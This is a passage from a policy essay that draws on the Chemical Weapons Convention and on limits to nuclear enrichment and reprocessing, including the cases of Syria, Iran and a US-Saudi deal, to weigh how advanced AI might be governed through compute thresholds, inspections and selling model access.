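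A company that uses 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year is below the Convention's threshold and does not have to declare it. The thresholds are meant to reveal programmes big enough to supply an army, but a terrorist group needs far smaller quantities. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few litres of sarin.

### What the treaty costs

Inspections are rare for most companies. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year during the pandemic and 200 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, it would inspect the average Schedule 2 site every five or six years and the average unscheduled organic site every 32 years.

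The Office of Technology Assessment greatly overestimated how many plants the treaty would open to inspection. It estimated that at least 10,000 American plants made enough unscheduled organic chemicals to be covered, and that more than 25,000 plants worldwide would be open to inspection. The actual total in 2024 was 5,072. Some companies may have failed to declare their plants, and the final rules may have exempted more plants than the study assumed.

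In the first American trial inspection, in 1989, the company spent about 100 staff hours preparing, which it valued at $10,000. The US Defense Department thought a real inspection could cost $200,000 to $500,000 at a large, complex site doing secret work, though the Office of Technology Assessment suspected this was too high. Even at $500,000 each, the 200 inspections in 2024 would have cost $100 million in total. That is about 0.03% of the $292 billion of products that the American chemical industry alone shipped in 1991, before adjusting for inflation. By comparison, American environmental rules cost the industry $4.9 billion in 1992.

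This estimate leaves out paperwork, which the study predicted would be a minor expense for large companies but a heavier burden for small ones. A small manufacturer that makes chemicals to order often can't predict next year's production, and it has to report some changes of plan five days in advance. Companies also worried that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets. According to the study, inspections might add only slightly to that risk, because there are many other ways to spy on a company.

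The paperwork is also often unreliable. In 2023, 807 transfers between members were large enough to declare, and the records for 567 of them had discrepancies. Most of these are probably bookkeeping errors, but they would make a real diversion harder to notice.

### Why the American industry supported it

Part of the American chemical industry made chemical weapons during the First World War, and it lobbied successfully against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. Its attitude changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

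The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons: the industry no longer made the weapons and so had no money at stake, it preferred helping to write the rules to having them imposed, and opposing a ban on poison gas would have looked terrible.

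The chemical industry helped write the rules, particularly the inspection procedures. In 1991 it asked negotiators to open many more plants to inspection. Under the earlier plan, inspectors would have gone mainly to plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Random inspections of a much wider group would spread the burden among more countries and make it harder to hide weapons production in an ordinary plant.

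Trade gave companies another reason to support ratification. If the United States had stayed out, member countries would eventually have had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with it. The association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

Opponents were not convinced. Rebarber (1994), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the treaty "a bad deal for America". Some people also doubted that the US Constitution allowed international inspectors to enter a private factory without a search warrant. The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect.

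### Chlorine and hidden weapons in Syria

By July 2023, the eight countries that had declared stockpiles of chemical weapons had destroyed all of them, more than 70,000 tonnes in total. The convention's members destroyed 74 of the 97 weapons factories they had declared and converted the other 23 to permitted uses. These figures exclude any weapons or factories that governments did not declare.

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up the stockpile it had declared. Its forces then used chlorine as a weapon. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

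Chlorine was the first poison gas that Germany used on the battlefield in 1915, but it isn't on any of the convention's schedules. The rule for organic chemicals doesn't cover it either, because it contains no carbon. The world makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year, for uses such as treating water and making plastics. Syria's chlorine attack was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, but nobody had to account for the chlorine beforehand. Listing chlorine probably wouldn't have helped much, because Syria could have truthfully said it needed the chemical for drinking water.

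Syria also hid much of its older programme. By the end of 2024 it had amended its original declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and work on six more chemical agents. If one member suspects another of cheating, the treaty lets it demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on the other's territory. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation.

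The OPCW has learned much more about Syria's chemical weapons programme since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations may have been involved. In August 2026, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria's main penalty under the treaty was losing its voting rights in 2021, seven years after the first reports of chlorine attacks. Syria regained them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

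### Adding Novichok to the list

Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. In March 2018, attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

These agents were not on any schedule at the time, although a chemist who had worked on them had made the programme public in the 1990s. Using one as a weapon was already illegal under the general purpose criterion, but companies and governments did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals. Members agreed to add them in November 2019, in the first change ever made to the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack and decades after the agents were invented.

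### The OPCW on artificial intelligence

AI could make such gaps more common by helping people design toxic chemicals that aren't on any list. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report from a working group of its scientific advisers, finds that AI is already speeding up the search for ways to make chemicals and predicting how toxic they will be. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a poison, but they could also help the OPCW anticipate threats the schedules don't cover.

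The working group focuses particularly on automated laboratories, which can increasingly be run remotely. If a weapons programme no longer needs many experienced chemists, inspectors may lose some of the signs they look for. The group recommends that the OPCW monitor the technology, test real uses of it and learn to evaluate the risks. It also recommends developing indicators of misuse and sharing them with members. Its recommendations come under five headings (monitoring, outreach, verification, the OPCW's own readiness and training for members), none of which is about restricting AI models.

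### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea for AI is to combine a broad ban on a purpose with a narrower list for inspectors. A law could forbid anyone to use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction, or to run an unauthorised copy of a system, whatever technique they use, so lawmakers would not have to predict how future models will work. Regulators could update a separate list of developers who must report what they are doing and admit inspectors.

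The treaty is also a good precedent for matching the strictness of a limit to the size of the market. It costs industry little partly because it leaves dangerous products on the market if enough people need them. Autonomous replication resembles a Schedule 1 chemical, since almost no customer wants it, and a near-total ban would cost very little. Weapons-relevant biology has a small but important legitimate market, so licensed users could keep it, as they do under trusted access. Coding and long autonomous work are more like chlorine. They are too valuable to withhold, so a treaty on this model would punish their misuse but do little to prevent it.

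The Convention's inspections suggest that rivals can admit outside inspectors without revealing all their secrets. In 2024 the OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection in China, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. An AI inspector might check how much computing power a laboratory used and who approved each training run, without seeing the training method.

Other features of the treaty, such as its support from industry, would be much harder to copy. American chemical companies supported the treaty partly because they had stopped making the weapons it banned. AI companies likewise have no bioweapons business to lose, but a ban on automated AI research would take away something they use every day and expect to need in order to compete.

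Inspectors can also track a chemical by weight. If a factory sells five tonnes of thiodiglycol, its stock falls by five tonnes and the buyer's should rise by the same amount. AI models can't be tracked this way, because a thief can copy a stolen model without limit while the developer still has the original. The number of requests a user makes is also poor evidence of their purpose. A million requests about software flaws could come from a criminal or a bank's security team, whereas fifty tonnes of nerve agent has no innocent explanation.

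Computing power is the closest equivalent to tonnage in AI, which is why Forethought's proposals apply above a threshold of computing power used in training. Such a threshold would go out of date quickly. If AI software becomes three to four times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a developer could train an equally capable model after three years with between 1/27 and 1/64 of the computing power. The 200-tonne threshold for inspecting phosgene plants doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of phosgene is as poisonous now as it was in 1997.

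A molecule's properties also stay the same, even if chemists find new uses for it, so regulators can classify it once and leave it on the list. AI models gain new abilities from one version to the next, sometimes without the developer intending it, as when Mythos learned to hack from general training. New versions can also arrive faster than the schedules have changed. Members needed 27 months to add Novichok agents, while Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months.

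Training a new frontier AI model may be easier to restrict than making chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a country can make chemical weapons with ordinary commercial equipment, whereas nuclear weapons need a large, specialised and expensive industry. Training is closer to the nuclear case, because it takes huge data centres full of advanced chips, which are much harder to hide than a batch of mustard gas. Running a stolen or published model is more like the chemical case, since anyone can rent the computers.

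## Promoting nuclear power while restricting enrichment and reprocessing

Since 1946, governments have tried to share nuclear power without sharing the means to build nuclear weapons. Whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves most dangerous chemicals on sale and checks how people use them, nuclear policy relies more on limiting uranium enrichment and plutonium separation to a few countries, which sell fuel to the rest. If this has worked without holding back nuclear power, it is a useful precedent for withholding a dangerous step in AI while selling what that step produces.

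### The two sensitive steps

The fuel cycle is the path uranium takes from the mine, through a reactor, to disposal. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, so enrichment plants raise the share. The same technology can raise it to about 90%, which is weapons grade.

Reactor fuel is closer to a bomb than it looks from those percentages. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Enriching uranium to 4.5% for fuel means removing about 840 of the other atoms, and going on to 90% means removing only about 150 more. Effort is not exactly proportional to these counts, but published estimates commonly say that making reactor fuel takes about 70% of the effort needed to make weapons-grade uranium. A country that has reached 20%, a level some research reactors use, has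 done most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons.

The other sensitive step is reprocessing. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel, mixed with waste so radioactive that it is very hard to handle. Reprocessing separates the plutonium, which can then be used in new fuel or in a weapon.

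A country that runs a reactor on supplied fuel, and neither enriches nor reprocesses, is much less of a worry. It cannot make a bomb from the fresh fuel without enriching it further, or from the spent fuel without reprocessing it. Inspectors can also count the fuel going in and out of the reactor building, which is too large to hide, whereas the centrifuges used in most enrichment plants can fit into small or underground sites. The remaining risk is that the country expels the inspectors and builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

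### Drawing the line

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a US government committee in 1946, proposed the first division between dangerous and safe nuclear activities. An international authority would carry out the dangerous ones, including mining uranium and producing weapons-usable material. Countries and companies could get licences for the safe ones, such as research and making medical isotopes. The committee rejected a total international monopoly partly because it would disrupt too much ordinary industry. MacAskill makes a similar objection to a single project for all advanced AI.

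The committee's safe category depended on "denatured" fuel, meaning material altered to make it hard to use in a bomb, which some reactors would have been licensed to use. A page on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* records that scientists who knew the secret details soon had to issue a clarification because the public had misunderstood how much safety denaturing could provide. The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

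In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear technology if they promised to keep it peaceful. This approach replaced the idea of international ownership. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, would check that countries kept their promises. Over the next two decades, supplier countries exported research reactors, trained foreign scientists and published much previously secret information, including on reprocessing.

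Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to get them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". The article mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Many countries read it as covering both, as long as inspectors can check them, while American governments have often denied that it creates a specific right to enrich.

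In 1974, India showed the weakness of relying on promises when it exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that ran with heavy water from the United States. India, which had never joined the treaty, called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 1978 guidelines asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

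The group now has 48 members. Since 2011, it has asked sellers of either technology to require the Additional Protocol or an equivalent regional arrangement. The protocol lets inspectors visit more places and look for undeclared work. The group's guidelines aren't binding, so the restriction depends largely on a small number of sellers choosing not to compete for these sales.

### The halt to American reprocessing

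The United States also tried to set an example. In October 1976 President Ford announced that commercial reprocessing should not go ahead until the world could manage the risk of proliferation, and in April 1977 President Carter deferred it indefinitely. They hoped other countries would conclude that a large nuclear industry did not need plutonium, but France, Britain and Japan carried on reprocessing.

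Cost seems to be a bigger reason than the halt for the absence of an American reprocessing industry. The only commercial plant to operate, at West Valley in New York, stopped in 1972, and in 1976 its owner gave up on reopening it because meeting new safety requirements would have cost too much. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company has built a plant since. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), a member of Congress asked in April 2026 what was stopping the industry, and a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official named Nieh answered that policy did not prohibit reprocessing and that investing in it was a commercial decision.

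### The Emirates agreement

In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest version of the division by giving up both enrichment and reprocessing. American officials came to call this commitment the "gold standard". The UAE then bought four reactors from South Korea. All four have operated since 2024 and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

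The Emirates reduced its dependence on any one seller by signing fuel contracts with six companies in 2012. Its nuclear company valued the contracts at about $3 billion and expected the fuel to generate 450 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which works out to less than $7 per megawatt-hour. The reactors cost more than $20 billion.

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country giving up the dangerous steps and keeping nearly all the commercial benefit. Conditions there were favourable, because the country was rich, had no nuclear industry to dismantle and wanted American support. Few others have followed it. Its agreement with the United States also lets it ask to reopen the terms if another country in the Middle East is offered a better deal by the United States.

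### What the forgone steps are worth

About 31 countries run nuclear power reactors, and about 19 of them have no enrichment plant. Of these, Canada and Romania use reactors that run on natural uranium, while the others, including Sweden, Spain and South Korea, buy enriched fuel or enrichment services abroad. South Korea gets about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power and exports reactors.

They can do this because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. In 2022 American plants spent about $31 to generate a megawatt-hour, including a little over $5, or 17%, on fuel. Enrichment typically makes up a quarter to a third of the fuel cost, so it accounts for about 4% to 6% of the total. The share is lower for a new plant that still has to repay its construction costs.

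A country that buys enrichment abroad loses less than that 4% to 6%, because it avoids paying for its own plant. If a foreign supplier charged a fifth more than a domestic plant would, electricity would cost about 1% more. Enriching in a small new plant would probably cost more than buying from a large established one. In the loss formula, the substitute, imported enrichment, therefore preserves roughly all of the value.

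Reprocessing was worth even less. Bunn, Fetter and colleagues (2003) calculated in *The Economics of Reprocessing vs. Direct Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* that recycling spent fuel in ordinary reactors would pay for itself only if uranium cost more than $360 per kilogram. It cost about $40 at the time. At $40, reprocessing would increase the cost of managing spent fuel by more than 80%, but it would add only 0.13 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, or $13 a year for a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours. A country could therefore reprocess for strategic reasons without raising electricity bills much, but it would not lose a profit by stopping.

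Later figures mostly support that conclusion. In *The Economics of Reprocessing Versus Direct Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Bunn, Holdren and colleagues (2005) expected that using fuel once would remain significantly cheaper than reprocessing for at least 50 years, even if nuclear power grew substantially. The price of uranium briefly approached $360 in 2007 and then fell. In 2025 it was mostly between $170 and $220, while inflation had raised the 2003 threshold to more than $600.

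Reprocessing has gone badly for most countries that kept it. Britain stopped in 2022 with about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, and decided in 2025 to treat it as waste. Japan began building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993, and by 2024 the plant's owner had postponed completion 27 times. France is the main exception. It reprocesses routinely and uses the plutonium in its reactors, though this does not prove that reprocessing saves money.

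Supporters of recycling think this accounting is too narrow. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Recycling Reconsidered* (2026) points to other products from spent fuel, including medical isotopes and fuel for new kinds of reactor. It also recommends letting the government's loan programme finance the plants, which suggests that private investors are not yet convinced. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) argues that better monitoring can reduce the risk, that countries seeking bombs have overwhelmingly used other routes, and that rivals pursued reprocessing despite American restraint. The last point is a fair criticism of the Ford and Carter policy as an example to others, but it does not show that the policy was expensive.

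The US government reversed its position in May 2025, when an executive order made recycling and reprocessing part of national policy (Federal Register, 2025). The same order ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus weapons plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2025). In April 2026 the Energy Department asked companies for plans to build and run reprocessing plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE turns to private sector to build out spent nuclear fuel recycling* (2026). If companies build them without large subsidies, the case that the halt to reprocessing sacrificed little will look weaker.

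### Unequal rights and uncertain supply

Countries without enrichment plants object that the rules favour those that already have them. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers kept their weapons and their plants, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group decide who else may buy the technology. When President Bush proposed in 2004 that no further countries should enrich or reprocess, several governments objected. Argentina and South Africa later showed renewed interest in enrichment, perhaps partly because they feared being shut out for good. Barring new owners can therefore give other countries a reason to acquire the technology while they still can.

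Customers also have to trust their suppliers. Russia has about 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and American utilities bought roughly a quarter of their enriched uranium from it before Congress voted in 2024 to ban the imports, with waivers available until 2028. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political reasons, but it holds only enough uranium to fuel about one large reactor from empty. Long-term contracts and competing sellers probably reassure customers more than the reserve does.

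Secrecy also failed to stop enrichment technology from spreading. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until American and European agencies exposed it in 2003 and 2004. The Suppliers Group could discourage its members from selling, but Khan's network operated outside it, and many of the companies that made parts for him did not know or did not ask what the parts were for.

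Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, and today nine do. Alliances, inspections and the cost of building a bomb all helped, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from restricting enrichment and reprocessing.

### Iran

Iran's only working nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. Iran built enrichment plants anyway, initially in secret and with help from Khan's network. In 2015 it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years and to accept tighter inspections. President Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%.

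Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites and cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The head of the IAEA has warned that this uranium could be enough for ten bombs. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that inspectors also know of a newer plant at Isfahan but not exactly where it is.

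Diplomacy has not settled the matter. Two days before a second war began on February 28, 2026, Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to fuel research reactors, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. In June, the United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal to end the war, which called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The 60 days set aside for nuclear talks ran out in August. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but China and Russia would probably oppose new penalties, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026).

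Since June 2025, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, most recently in September 2026. This supports the original technical division, since the reactor on supplied fuel has remained open to inspection while the enrichment programme has led to two wars. It also shows the limits of an economic offer. With one reactor and a willing fuel supplier, Iran had almost no commercial reason to enrich, but its foreign minister has called enrichment a matter of national pride and dignity, according to NIAC's *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution Presses Iran for Transparency*. Cheap fuel cannot replace that pride, or the strategic value of being able to build a bomb quickly for a country with Iran's enemies.

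### The Saudi exception

The United States has never directly transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, but an agreement it signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 could allow it to do so. The two countries will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If they then agree, Saudi Arabia could host a plant that enriches uranium to 5%, or up to 20% after another study. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol.

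One option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never learn how the centrifuges work. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, doubts that the United States could keep information from leaking or protect the plant in a war. She also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium alone or with another partner after ten years if the study comes out against it.

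The agreement's future is unclear. President Trump has said there will be "no enrichment of material", despite the agreement's text. He has also said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several countries recognised Israel. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to come into force in December, though the newly elected Congress could make it hard to carry out.

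Supporters of the U.S.-Saudi agreement argue that Russia or China would otherwise help Saudi Arabia on looser terms. The Arms Control Association replies that neither has supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology so far, and that Russia prefers to sell reactors with fuel for the reactors' lifetime because that is more profitable. If so, suppliers' commercial interests help limit the spread of the technology. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that other countries may now ask for the same terms. The United Arab Emirates' own agreement entitles it to do so.

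### Supplying AI as a service

As with nuclear fuel, a few suppliers can carry out a dangerous step and sell the result with little loss to customers, if the product is as good as what customers could make and they trust the supply. A small number of inspected laboratories could similarly train the most capable models and sell their use to everyone else. Laboratories already prefer to sell access rather than parameters, much as Russia prefers to sell fuel. Claude Security, which runs Mythos on customers' behalf, is a small example of selling access.

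Trust would be harder to earn in AI than in nuclear power, as Fable's sudden suspension in June 2026 showed. A nuclear power plant refuels only every year or two and can store spare fuel, so it has time to find another supplier. A company that runs its payroll on a rented model loses the service immediately if access is cut off. Countries that depend on American models will probably want something like the fuel reserve in Kazakhstan, such as a neutral operator that promises to keep a capable model running. Otherwise they have a good reason to build their own models or use open-weight ones.

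Dangerous capabilities are much harder to separate from the commercial product in AI than in nuclear power. A power reactor cannot enrich uranium, and running one does not teach the buyer how to build a centrifuge. A good coding model already has many of the dangerous skills, and customers can copy some of them through distillation.

Stolen AI models would also spread faster than stolen nuclear technology, because a thief could use a model the same day. After Khan left the Netherlands in 1975, Pakistan still needed years of work and a large industrial effort before it could enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

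The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is in what a country loses by forgoing the restricted technology. The Emirates has electricity as good as France's, and it will not fall behind because France enriches uranium, since enrichment plants cannot be used to design better ones. If automated AI research improves models as quickly as laboratories hope, a country that agreed to forgo it would depend on its suppliers to share each improvement, and those suppliers could keep the best models for themselves. Iran refused to give up enrichment despite having almost no commercial use for it, so governments would presumably be even more reluctant to give up something that might decide which economies lead.
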